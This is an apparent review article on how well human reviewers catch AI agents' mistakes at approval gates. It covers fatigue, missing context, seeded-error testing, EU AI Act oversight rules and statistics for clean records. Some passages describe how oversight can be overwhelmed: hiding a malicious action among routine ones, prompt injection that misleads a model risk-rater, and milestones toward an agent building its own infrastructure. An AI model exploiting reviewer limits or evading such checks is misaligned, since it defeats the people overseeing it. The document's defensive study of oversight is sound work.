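If reviewers do miss a larger share of mistakes when mistakes are rare, they will get worse at catching an agent's mistakes as the agent improves. Suppose the agent's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, and the reviewer goes from catching 70% of mistakes to catching 15%. If the reviewer never rejects correct work, the rejection rate drops from 7% to 0.15%. The error rate has fallen by a factor of 10, but the rejection rate has fallen by a factor of almost 50, so the approval record overstates the improvement. Using a detection rate measured in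 the first month, when mistakes were common, would not correct for this.

#### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the decline in a reviewer's attention as requests accumulate, and it can occur whatever the reviewer thinks of the agent. Anthropic's testers seemed to show it within a single session, though their decline may have had another cause. In the browser game, players' miss rates fell over the first few commands and rose again towards the end of a session, though running out of time may have contributed to the rise. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure.

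In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people over months as they repeatedly reviewed AI agents' code for popular open-source projects. The researchers compared the earlier half of each person's reviews with the later half. Across 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews asking for changes fell by half. People left 22% fewer comments on specific lines of code in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first tenth. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general.

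Yu and colleagues found that as people reviewed agents' code over months, they approved more of it and commented less. They treat the fall in comments as a sign of declining effort, because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. But better code would produce the same pattern, since reviewers have less to comment on when less is wrong. The study had no direct measure of code quality, so it can't show whether the reviewers were fatigued or the agents had improved enough to justify more trust.

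#### Missing context and workload

Sometimes an attentive reviewer misses a mistake because the approval prompt doesn't show it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send only summary totals to an external auditor. The agent later asks permission to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The user has approved the recipient and the tool, and the file name is unremarkable, but nothing in the request shows that the agent copied the raw invoice rows into the file several steps earlier.

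Participants in that experiment caught 45% of violations with an ordinary prompt, 57% when they also saw the exact details of the action, and 68% when they saw the user's original instruction and a full log of events as well. They caught 76% with a screen that organised the same facts around the consequence, though the increase from 68% could be due to chance. Only 20 participants used each screen.

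Similar problems occur outside the laboratory. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 incident reports about agents and files, and finds uninformative approval prompts in 31 of them. These prompts showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. Approving a command that runs a script also approves everything in the script. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) finds that some developers treated test results as guarantees that an agent's code was correct. Developers who relied on tests in this way would have missed every silent defect in Dissanayake and colleagues' study.

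Reviewers take longer to decide when they are given more context. The median decision took 16 seconds with the ordinary prompt and 33 seconds with the organised screen, and participants' ratings of their workload rose by more than half. At those speeds, 100 approvals a day would take about 27 minutes with the ordinary prompt and 55 with the organised screen. If a team adds context without reducing the number of requests, its reviewers may stop reading the added context.

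People watching an agent work live have to divide their attention, so they can miss some of what it does. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised agents on websites with manipulative designs, such as hidden terms or unwanted default options. Supervision made them less likely to fall for the tricks in 14 of 16 tasks, largely because they often stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected. But they concentrated on the agent's path and noticed less of the rest of the page. Eight participants said that switching between the agent's written plan and its actions on screen often made them miss actions.

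### Fewer and better-explained decisions

Many of these experiments tested hurried people with little at stake, or people who lacked the facts they needed. Defenders of approval gates can fairly argue that an expert who reviews a few consequential decisions, with the evidence attached, should do much better. In support, people did better when they were given more context, and advanced programmers did better than beginners. People also reject Claude Code's plans much more often than its permission prompts, which suggests that they engage more with plans, but not that they find the errors in them.

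Some of the strongest evidence that people can catch mistakes comes from medical records. *For the record*, a 2026 review of software that drafts clinical notes, cites a study in which human review reduced the share of speech-recognition notes with clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. If the reviewers introduced no new errors, they fully corrected nearly nine in ten of the faulty notes. Conditions were favourable, though, because almost two thirds of the notes had a serious error, which gave reviewers good reason to keep looking. *For the record* also warns that omissions may be particularly hard to spot, because the reader has to notice that something is missing.

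O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026), in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, ran a randomised trial with nine general cardiologists and the records of 107 patients with suspected inherited heart disease. For each patient, one cardiologist worked alone and another could read an AI system's assessment and question it. Both had the written reports and the raw test data, such as heart scans. Specialists who did not know which assessments had AI help found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of the assisted ones and 24.3% of the others. The cardiologists reported apparent fabrications by the AI in about 8% of cases, and the system often corrected itself when they challenged it.

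These experts had time, original evidence and a reason to care about each case, and they got better results with the AI than without it. But O'Sullivan and colleagues planted no errors, so nobody knows how many of the AI's mistakes the cardiologists missed. The trial also compared assisted cardiologists with unassisted ones. It would have needed to compare the AI alone with the AI plus a cardiologist to measure what a reviewer adds.

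*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics that found no detectable difference between the notes of specialists who had a chatbot's material and those who did not. This offers a little more reassurance because it is evidence against wholesale copying, but it does not show that the specialists would have caught an error in the material.

Good explanations do not reliably help either. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that giving clinicians the reasons for an AI's decision does not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase their trust in wrong recommendations. An agent's explanation of its own proposal clearly carries this risk. The screens that helped in the invoice experiment showed facts from a separate record of the agent's actions, which the reviewer could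 check.

Reducing the number of decisions may not by itself make ordinary reviewers more careful. In another arm of Yan's experiment, a model let 8 routine actions through and asked participants about the remaining 10, including all 7 that went beyond the task, so most of the prompts deserved a refusal. These participants approved 46% of the overreaching actions, compared with 40% among participants who were asked about all 18 actions. They had no special expertise and saw the same short descriptions as everyone else, so the result does not show how well experts with proper evidence would do.

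## How to test and improve the reviewers

The detection rates in these experiments range from 13.6% to about two thirds, which is too wide for an organisation to pick one and apply it to its own staff. It can instead measure its reviewers' detection rate by giving them proposals it already knows to be wrong and counting how many they catch.

### Planting known mistakes

A seeded error is a known mistake that the organisation places among the agent's real proposals. Hsu and colleagues propose a test of this kind for financial firms, which they call "habituation testing". The firm periodically gives the reviewer harmless but materially incorrect proposals, intercepts them, and measures how many the reviewer catches. Their paper is a working draft and reports no results from the test.

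At the shop that issues refunds, a test could run like this:

1. Someone collects wrong refunds that the shop has discovered in the past and writes new proposals on the same pattern, such as 400 dollars for a 40-dollar lamp, or a payment to a different customer with the same surname.
2. At random moments, the software shows the reviewer one of these in place of a real proposal, perhaps once in every 100. Reviewers know that the shop runs tests, but not when.
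3. The software gives each seeded error a tag that the reviewer can't see, and the payment step refuses anything with that tag, whatever the reviewer decides. The real proposal then goes to the reviewer in the usual way.
4. The shop records the decision, the reason, the action class, and how many proposals the reviewer had already handled in that session.
5. Before calculating the agent's rejection rate, an analyst removes the seeded errors from the approval record. If ten of them among 1,000 real proposals led to nine extra rejections, leaving them in would raise the rate from 3% to 3.9%.

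The planted proposals should be harmless, as Hsu and colleagues require, in case the block fails. The shop can recover a mistaken refund to a test account, but nobody should plant a working command that deletes the customer database. For dangerous actions, it is safer to change only the text on the screen, as Anthropic did with its testers, so that there is no command to run.

Airports have tested screeners this way for more than two decades. Threat image projection software adds pictures of guns, knives or bombs to the X-ray images of real bags, then notifies the screener that the threat was a test. Real bombs are so rare that ordinary work would never show whether a screener could spot one. An approval gate has a milder form of this problem once the agent is fairly good, because its errors are rare. Seeding a convincing error takes more work at an approval gate than at an airport, because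 a gun in a cabin bag is recognizable as a threat by itself, while a refund is wrong only in relation to an order and a returns policy.

### How much a test can tell

Suppose a reviewer catches 18 of 20 seeded errors. The best estimate of the reviewer's detection rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. A reviewer with a true rate of 70% would still catch 18 or more about one time in 28.

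How much this uncertainty matters depends on how good the reviewer is. If the rejection rate is 3% and there are no false rejections, detection rates of 68% and 99% imply unsupervised error rates of 4.4% and 3.0% for the agent. Many organisations could accept that range. But if the reviewer catches only 3 of 20 seeded errors, the interval for the detection rate runs from 3% to 38%, and the agent's error rate could be anywhere from 8% to more than 90%. So 20 seeded errors can be enough to show that a reviewer is fairly good, but they can't make a poor reviewer's approval record useful evidence about the agent.

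Larger tests take time, because a reviewer who handles 100 proposals a day, one of them seeded, needs a month of working days to see 20 seeded errors and most of a year to see 200. If the reviewer caught 180 of those 200, the interval would narrow to about 85% to 94%. Breaking the results down by action class and position in the session again leaves few seeded errors in each group. Showing reliably that detection falls from 17% early in a session to 5% late on, as it did among Anthropic's testers, takes roughly 100 seeded errors at each stage. Pooling results from several reviewers can reach that number, but the average may hide one person who approves everything.

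The test must also track false rejections. Reviewers who expect a penalty for each missed seed can protect themselves by refusing anything slightly unusual, which improves their score but makes them less useful. A second person can check for this by looking through the rejections of real requests. Hsu and colleagues say that habituation tests need labour protections and safeguards against punitive use, and they have not yet established what score is adequate.

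### When seeded errors mislead

Seeded errors are usually easier to catch than real ones, because the person who writes them has to think of them first. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of the seeded errors but only 45% of the agent's own. If they reject 3% of the agent's work, and every rejection is correct, dividing by the seeded catch rate gives an estimated error rate of 3.3%, when the true rate is 6.7%. Using copies of the agent's past mistakes as seeded errors helps, but only with the kinds of mistakes that somebody eventually noticed.

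In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) describe a good way to create subtle mistakes in code. They altered what programs did, for example by making a scoring program accept answers with a similar meaning when its documentation required an exact match. They kept a change only if the program still passed its existing tests and failed a new test that the original version passed. Each change was therefore demonstrably wrong, but anyone who relied on the existing tests would miss it. They built these cases to evaluate AI monitors, but an organisation could plant the same sort of changes in code that it gives to human reviewers.

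It also helps to ask reviewers what they thought was wrong. Otherwise, a reviewer who rejects a misdirected refund because the email sounds rude would get credit for catching the wrong account number. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes an experiment in which reviewers had up to an hour to find 36 errors planted in a research paper that an agent had written. They had to give a summary, a location and an explanation for each finding, which the researchers could compare with the planted errors.

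Reviewers may also learn to recognise the tests. If every seeded refund uses an order from last year, or if colleagues swap notes about the seeded errors, reviewers will catch more of the seeded errors but no more of the real ones. One check is to compare how often reviewers catch new seeded errors with how often they catch reused ones. A better check is to audit some approved actions and see whether reviewers miss real errors more often than seeded ones. Hsu and colleagues list as an open research question whether tests of complacency predict how people respond to unusual cases in real operations.

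The tests can also change the behaviour they measure. If one real proposal in 200 is wrong and the shop plants a mistake in one in 100, the reviewer meets mistakes about three times as often as before, and probably checks more carefully as a result. The extra care is welcome while the testing lasts. But the reviewer may have caught a smaller share of mistakes before testing began, so it is risky to use the measured catch rate to correct an old approval record.

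### A second, blind review

Another way to estimate what reviewers miss is to use the agent's real errors. Suppose two people, Ana and Ben, judge the same proposals without seeing each other's decisions. Ana finds 30 errors and Ben finds 24. Both of them find 18 of these errors, so together they find 36 different ones.

Ben found 18 of Ana's 30, or 60%. If he is equally good at finding the errors that Ana missed, his 24 must be about 60% of the total, which makes 40 errors in all. As a formula,

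total = (Ana's finds × Ben's finds) / shared finds = 30 × 24 / 18 = 40

That leaves about 4 errors that neither of them found, and Ana's detection rate is about 30 out of 40, or 75%. Ecologists call this method capture–recapture and use it to estimate the number of fish in a lake, by tagging one catch and counting the tagged fish in the next. The estimate is rough with numbers this small, and the true total could reasonably be anything from the 36 they found to about 45.

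The calculation assumes that each reviewer's chance of finding an error doesn't depend on whether the other found it. In practice, some errors are hard for everyone to find. Suppose there are 200 errors, and each reviewer finds 80% of the 100 easy ones and 10% of the 100 hard ones. Ana and Ben will each find about 90, and about 65 of these will be the same. The formula then gives a total of about 125, which implies that they missed about 10 errors between them, when they actually missed about 85. The estimate is too low because both reviewers find mostly easy errors, which makes their finds overlap heavily, and the formula gives a lower total when the overlap is larger.

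An error that the screen doesn't show is the extreme case. If neither Ana nor Ben can tell that a file called report.csv contains raw invoice rows, comparing their decisions won't reveal the error. The estimate also comes out too low if Ben can see Ana's decisions and tends to follow them. So it is usually best to treat the estimated total as a minimum, and 75% as the largest share of errors Ana is likely to be catching.

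Other problems make the estimate too high. If Ana looks mainly at amounts and Ben mainly at names, they will find few of the same errors, which raises the estimated total. False alarms raise it too. If 6 of the 12 errors that only Ana reported were actually correct refunds, removing them would lower the total from 40 to 32, so somebody has to confirm each reported error before doing the arithmetic.

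In a real example, the two people who read the ordering agent's conversations for Zhang and colleagues flagged 15 and 9 conversations, with 8 in common. Together they flagged 16, and the overlap gives an estimate of about 17 faulty conversations in total, which suggests they missed about one. The true number could be higher, because both readers used the same transcripts and written criteria, and both would have missed anything the transcripts left out.

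A second review doubles the labour, so most organisations could do it only for a random sample. It avoids the risk that seeded errors are unrealistic, but seeded errors can include mistakes that both reviewers would miss. An organisation that can use both methods should probably do so, and should be suspicious if they give very different detection rates.

### Fewer requests

Reviewers may score poorly because they get too many requests. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) built a model in which showing the reviewer fewer actions makes the system safer. Turan chose the model's 125 coding-agent actions to include many hard cases, labelled them by hand, and classed 83 as dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. Simple rules and a language model give each action a risk score. Actions below a threshold run automatically, and the rest go to the reviewer.

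The reviewer starts out perfect and stays so up to a capacity of *C* requests. After that, the chance of catching a dangerous action falls by two percentage points with each request until it reaches 20%. Writing *q* for that chance and *n* for the number of requests so far,

*q* = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

Sending the reviewer too little lets dangerous actions run automatically. Sending too much means that dangerous actions reach a tired reviewer. The safest point lies in between:

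| Capacity (*C*) | Safest share of actions to send to the reviewer | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

These reviewers were simulated. Turan says that the result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, and that only a study with real people could show where the safest point is. The model also overstates how reliable reviewers are, since real people make mistakes even when they are fresh.

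The benefit also depends on the risk score. Even an exhausted reviewer in this model catches a fifth of dangerous actions, so withholding requests at random would on average let more dangerous actions through. Withholding helps only because the score holds back safe actions more often than dangerous ones, which brings the dangerous ones to the reviewer sooner. An organisation that cuts requests without checking what its filter lets through could therefore make things worse. In Yan's study, which tested real people, participants did no better with 10 prompts than with 18, though neither number would tire most people.

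People may also disagree about which actions are risky enough to send for review. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions in the role of three reviewers. The "cautious" one called 45 safe and the "pragmatic" one 87. Agreement among the three was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. These reviewers were also simulated, so the figure is only weak evidence of how much human reviewers would differ.

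An attacker could exploit a reviewer's limits by hiding one malicious action among routine ones. In Turan's model, a gate that sent 88% of routine actions for approval let the malicious action through 40% of the time after 50 routine ones, while a gate that sent 26% kept the attack from succeeding until there were about 100 routine actions. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, raises the related concern that oversight of systems with several agents can saturate before people can intervene.

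AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns against letting a language model make the final risk rating for a request if the model has read the untrusted material the request is based on, because text planted there could lead it to mark a dangerous action as low-risk. It recommends using fixed rules instead. Reviewers can also approve a routine operation once and let later matches through, provided that somebody can revoke the permission and it covers only a specific command or resource, since approving a whole type of operation in effect ends human oversight of it.

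### Better evidence and whole plans

More context helped people in the invoice experiment but also slowed them down. AWS suggests highlighting the key factors so that people don't have to search raw logs, but this is vendor guidance with no measurements to support it.

Choosing what to highlight is hard when an agent has taken hundreds of steps. Sun and colleagues wrote software that groups the evidence from a long task into individual behaviours, links each one to its source, and passes the result to an AI monitor, which picks out decisions the user should verify, such as deleting saved data during a clean-up. In most comparisons across eight models, the monitors chose decisions and located evidence better with the software. But on 100 real coding sessions, no model scored above 0.61 out of 1 on any of the three measures, with or without the software. Sun and colleagues scored the monitors'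 answers, so it is still unknown whether people who read those answers catch more mistakes.

Reviewers can also judge a plan before the agent starts. Hsu and colleagues include structured plan review in their catalogue of controls, but without evidence of how well it works. The reviewer makes one decision instead of many and sees what each step is for. But a reviewer who approves a plan to "send the totals to the auditor" can't tell whether the agent will later put the wrong rows in the file. The agent may also depart from its plan. It seems sensible to review the plan first, then ask the reviewer again about any departure from it and any irreversible step.

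### Shifts, rotation and the right to refuse

EU aviation security rules also limit how long airport screeners can review X-ray images, normally to 20 minutes without a break, followed by at least ten minutes away from the screen. No comparable standard exists for approving an agent's actions, and 20 minutes may be wrong for work that involves reading code. An organisation can set its own limit by recording when each seeded error appears in a session and whether the reviewer catches it, then capping sessions at the point where detection starts to drop.

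Breaks do nothing about the slower change that Yu and colleagues found over months of code review. To address it, the researchers suggest rotating reviewers, having a second person inspect long runs of approvals, and showing reviewers how their own approval rate has changed, alongside data on defects found later. Among reviewers whose approval rate changed by at least five percentage points, 65% became more approving and 35% became less approving, so a team average could hide both changes.

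Rotating reviewers makes most sense if approval rises because of a reviewer's history with the agent. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) offers some evidence that it does. In its analysis of open-source code reviews, approval rose with the number of agent contributions a person had already reviewed, while the calendar date made almost no difference. If approval rose mainly because agents improved, the date should have mattered more. Experienced reviewers may still have had good reasons for their trust, and rotating them out loses what they know about the code.

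The same study shows why it is hard to judge reviewers' attention from their comments. Half the comments on specific lines of code were 11 words or shorter, and reviewers cared about different things, such as naming or tests, so simple measures of wording could not track everyone's effort. Seeding an error and checking whether reviewers catch it tests their attention more directly.

Reviewers also need to be able to say no. A reviewer who has to clear a queue by a deadline, and whose manager complains about each delay, will approve doubtful proposals even if the screen is well designed. AWS recommends a safe default for unanswered requests, which helps because a slow review then doesn't turn into an approval.

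### What EU law requires of human overseers

The EU's AI Act will make some of this a legal duty for systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. A refund agent would probably fall outside that class. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

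- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum. Two people who each catch 60% of wrong matches would together miss 16% if their misses were independent, but more if they tend to miss the same ones.

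According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This comes close to giving overseers a legal right to refuse approval, and arguably a right to enough time to check.

None of these requirements is in force yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, under Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. Systems already on the market by the relevant date have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, except that those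 meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

Article 14 of the AI Act sets no minimum detection rate and doesn't explicitly require anyone to test the overseers. Its only requirement on automation bias is that people can remain aware of it, and the experiments that Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed suggest that instructions do not prevent it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers neglects the design and working conditions that cause the bias, and that the awareness requirement will be hard to enforce. A year of seeded-error results would be much stronger evidence than a training certificate that a company's people can oversee a system effectively.

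## How many clean cases are needed

Even a perfect reviewer sees only a limited number of cases. Suppose for now that the shop's reviewer catches every wrong refund and never rejects a correct one, which sets aside undetected errors and selection. The record then shows exactly which of the agent's proposals were wrong. But a poor agent can get ten refunds right by luck, so the shop still has to decide how long a clean record must be.

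### The zero-failure bound

If the agent gets each refund wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, it gets *N* in a row right with probability (1 − ε)^*N*. An agent that is wrong a quarter of the time will still get ten in a row right about 6% of the time.

The shop picks a small probability δ, usually 5%, and asks for a run so long that an agent with an unacceptable error rate would produce it no more often than that. It sets

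(1 − ε)^*N* = δ

and solves for *N*:

*N* = ln δ / ln(1 − ε)

For small error rates and a δ of 5%, the number of clean cases needed is close to 3/ε, so ruling out an error rate of 1 in 100 takes about 300 clean cases. Taneja and Weber apply the formula to their software's default threshold of ten approvals in a row. At 95% confidence, ten clean cases can't rule out an error rate as high as 25.9%.

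| Error rate to rule out, at 95% confidence | Cases needed with no errors | Cases needed with one error | Average reviews to reach the clean run if each rejection resets the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 202 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 392 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 | 965 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 947 | 3,807 |

The 25.9% is the highest error rate that ten clean cases do not rule out, since an agent with that rate would still produce them 5% of the time. It is not the chance that the eleventh refund will be wrong, because an agent that never makes mistakes would also produce ten clean cases. To calculate that chance, the shop has to say how likely it thought each error rate was before the test. If it considered every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely, the chance of an error after *N* clean cases is 1/(*N* + 2), or 8.3% after ten. Even that is probably too high for a decent agent, because few people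 would initially think a 90% error rate was as likely as a 1% one.

### The cost of starting again

The last column of the table is Taneja and Weber's estimate of the work involved when a rejection sets the count back to zero. If *p* is the chance that a proposal is correct, the average number of reviews before the first run of *N* correct ones is

(1 − *p*^*N*) / ((1 − *p*)*p*^*N*)

With an error rate of 2%, *p* is 0.98 and a run of 149 takes about 965 reviews. Taneja and Weber think several hundred reviews may be reasonable for frequent, low-stakes actions if the organisation can spread them over months. For rarer actions, they treat the result as a sign that the organisation can't responsibly automate this way.

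The figure of 965 reviews is for an agent right at the limit, which the rule is meant to keep out. An agent that is wrong only 0.2% of the time would need about 174 reviews, not many more than the minimum.

But the reset also weakens the guarantee. An agent with a 2% error rate has only a 5% chance of getting its first 149 refunds right. However, it can start again after each rejection, so it is certain to get 149 in a row if the shop lets it continue long enough. With a threshold of ten, an agent that gets one refund in five wrong will be promoted after about 42 reviews on average.

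Taneja and Weber mention a Bayesian estimate as an alternative that keeps the history. Suppose the reviewer has checked 400 refunds and rejected two, the second at case 350. Under the reset rule, the agent has a count of 50 and needs 99 more clean cases. A Bayesian estimate uses all 400 cases. If the shop began by treating every error rate as equally likely, its average estimate after *k* errors in *n* cases is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which here is 0.75%. The shop can be 95% sure that the rate is below about 1.6%, so the agent already meets a 2% limit.

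The estimate depends somewhat on where the shop started, although 400 cases outweigh most reasonable starting points. It also assumes that the old cases still describe the current agent. Taneja and Weber keep the reset for now because an auditor can check it just by counting.

### Similar cases

The formula assumes that cases are independent, but an agent's cases often resemble one another. If a faulty batch of lamps produces dozens of nearly identical complaints, an agent that handles the first one correctly will probably handle the rest correctly too. At the extreme, 150 refunds might fall into 15 groups of ten, with the agent getting each group entirely right or entirely wrong. A clean record would then contain only 15 independent cases, which could not rule out an error rate of 18%.

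Software failures tend to cluster. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives some of the reasons. A series of similar inputs can keep a program in conditions where it fails, and a first failure can corrupt its internal state and make further failures more likely. An agent that saves a wrong note about the returns policy and rereads it for every customer would have the second problem.

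Salako and Zhao also calculated how much confidence a cautious assessor can justify when the test results might be linked. In one example, the assessor starts out 75% confident that a safety system fails at most once in 100,000 uses, and has to show that it fails at most once in 10,000. If the tests are known to be independent, each clean result raises the assessor's confidence. If successes and failures might come in runs, the confidence the assessor can justify rises at first and then falls as clean results accumulate.

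This happens because a very long clean run can also be explained by tests that are all easy in the same way, or by a checker that overlooks failures. If the results were perfectly linked, the first would determine all the others, and a million clean tests would be no more evidence than one. Salako and Zhao deliberately calculate the worst case, so their result is not a reason to prefer short records, but it does mean that a manager should be suspicious of an implausibly clean record. In some of their examples, a record with a few failures eventually supports more confidence than a spotless one, because the failures show that the tests were able to fail.

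Laboratory testers can make their cases independent. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026), for example, tests control software by resetting the simulator before each trial and drawing new starting conditions and disturbances at random. An approval gate has to take cases as customers send them, and these may not be independent. The shop can at least count different situations instead of refunds, so that forty complaints about the same lamp count as one or two cases.

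### Many classes and repeated looks

The 5% risk of being misled applies to a single test. An organisation that keeps separate counts for each resource and action class, as Taneja and Weber's software does, could easily run 100 tests at once. If the agent's error rate were exactly at the limit in all 100, about five would pass by luck, and the chance of at least one doing so would be 99.4%. In practice the agent will be clearly better or worse than the limit in many of them, so fewer are likely to pass by luck. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% among the 100 tests, which raises the requirement for a 2% limit from 149 clean cases to 377.

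Stopping when the record looks good can also mislead a manager. Suppose the shop plans to require 149 clean cases, but the agent makes a mistake at case 60. The manager switches to the rule that allows one error in 236 cases, then, after a second mistake, extends the test to 313 cases to allow two. Any one of these rules, chosen in advance, would pass an agent with a 2% error rate no more than 5% of the time. If the manager tries them in turn, the chance of passing that agent rises to 7.5% by the second rule and 9.3% by the third. If the manager can keep extending the test forever, the agent is certain to pass.

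A sequential test avoids this problem by allowing for repeated looks from the start. The statistician Abraham Wald developed tests of this kind in the 1940s. Suppose the shop wants to distinguish an agent that is wrong 2% of the time from one that is wrong 0.5%. It keeps a score that starts at 1. Each correct refund multiplies the score by 0.995/0.98, or about 1.015, because the better agent is slightly more likely to get a refund right. Each wrong refund multiplies it by 0.005/0.02, or 0.25. The shop promotes the agent if the score ever reaches 20.

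If the agent's true error rate is 2%, the average multiplier is

0.98 × (0.995/0.98) + 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.995 + 0.005 = 1

The score is therefore like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with 1 dollar and can't borrow has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 dollars, so this agent has at most a 5% chance of ever being promoted, however often the manager checks the score. An agent with a higher error rate has a smaller chance.

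With the extra freedom, a perfectly clean record has to contain 198 cases instead of 149. An agent that makes a mistake no longer has to start over, but it needs about 91 more clean cases to make up for it. An agent that is wrong 0.5% of the time would need about 370 cases on average.

In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) set a similar standard for tests of dangerous capabilities. The chance that an evaluator ever certifies an unsafe agent must stay within a chosen limit, even if the evaluator decides along the way what to test next and when to stop. They warn that anyone who chooses the number of tests or the pass rule after seeing results must recalculate the error probability for the whole procedure.

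### From one action to many

An error rate that seems low for one action can lead to several mistakes over a year's work. Suppose the shop has ruled out error rates above 0.5% and the agent then makes 1,000 refunds unattended. Taneja and Weber calculate that if the agent's true error rate is exactly 0.5%, it will make five mistakes on average and have a 99.3% chance of making at least one.

Five wrong refunds of 40 dollars cost 200 dollars, which the shop can probably accept, but it might not accept five wrongly deleted customer accounts. For a 95% chance of no mistakes in 1,000 deletions, the error rate has to be below about 0.005%. The shop would need about 58,400 clean cases to rule out a higher rate.

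Errors also add up within a task. An agent that gets each step wrong 0.5% of the time will make at least one mistake in about 9.5% of 20-step tasks.

Other harms happen only if the agent completes a series of steps, such as those needed to set up its own computing infrastructure. Developers can test for this by dividing the task into milestones and starting the agent several times from a prepared state just before each one. The record is clean if the agent never gets past a milestone. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove that what developers can conclude from such a record about repeated attempts depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails.

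Let *k* be the number of milestones, *p* the chance of passing each one, and *B* the total number of tries at milestones. If each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it needs *k* successes in a row, and its chance of finishing is at most (*B* − *k* + 1)*p*^*k*. If it keeps the milestones it has passed, the successes can fall on any *k* of the *B* tries, and its chance of finishing is at most *p*^*k* times the number of ways to choose *k* tries from *B*. With four milestones and 100 tries, the number multiplying *p*^*k* is 97 in the first case and about 3.9 million in the second.

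Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply their results to a 2024 evaluation in which two of Google's Gemini models each failed all ten runs at each of four milestones. They calculate how many attempts an agent with that record could make while keeping its chance of finishing at or below 1%, with 97.5% confidence. If every failure erases all progress, the formula gives 169 attempts, and a more exact computer-assisted proof raises this to 185. If the agent keeps its progress, the limit is only 10. A coding agent whose files survive a failed attempt may be closer to the second situation.

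These guarantees assume that the agent's chance of passing a milestone in real use is never higher than in the test, whatever has happened earlier. The test can't confirm this, even if the average success rate is low. Suppose that 1% of the time the agent has found a password that makes every step succeed, and otherwise every step fails. If two milestones were tested separately, the agent would pass each 1% of the time. Multiplying these rates gives a 0.01% chance of passing both at the first try, but the real chance is 1%, because the same password works for both. This is the same problem as with similar cases, but here it means a dangerous outcome is 100 times as likely as calculated.

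### Failures too rare to test for

For a catastrophic action, an organisation might want an error rate below one in a million. The zero-failure bound then requires about 3 million clean cases. A reviewer who handles 100 cases each working day would need about 120 years to review them.

Engineers faced this problem with aircraft and nuclear reactors decades before AI agents existed. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses the requirement that a civil airliner have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. This requirement is less strict than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years of flying.

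If an observer starts with no knowledge of a system and sees it run for some period without failing, the chance that it will run for the same period again without failing is only about 50%. To expect even odds of a billion hours without failure, the observer would first have to watch a billion hours without failure. Likewise, after 1,000 clean refund cases, the odds that the next 1,000 will be clean are roughly even.

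In the same year, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* calculated how long it would take to see one failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. With 10,000 copies running at once, the expected time is 114 years. One failure would still be too little evidence to estimate the failure rate well.

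Butler and Finelli identify an exception that could matter for agents. Testing becomes feasible if a system acts rarely in real use but runs quickly in tests. A system that receives one input a month and takes a tenth of a second to test on each would need only 16 days of testing to meet the same standard of reliability. They caution that systems that act less often usually take longer to run, and that someone has to check whether each answer is right. Testers could run an agent that occasionally changes a database through many simulated changes overnight, but the result would only be as good as the simulation and the checks.

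The best-known calculation of this kind concerns driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) calculates that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are at least as safe. This is the same zero-failure bound, with each mile counted as a case. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would take more than 12 years to cover that distance.

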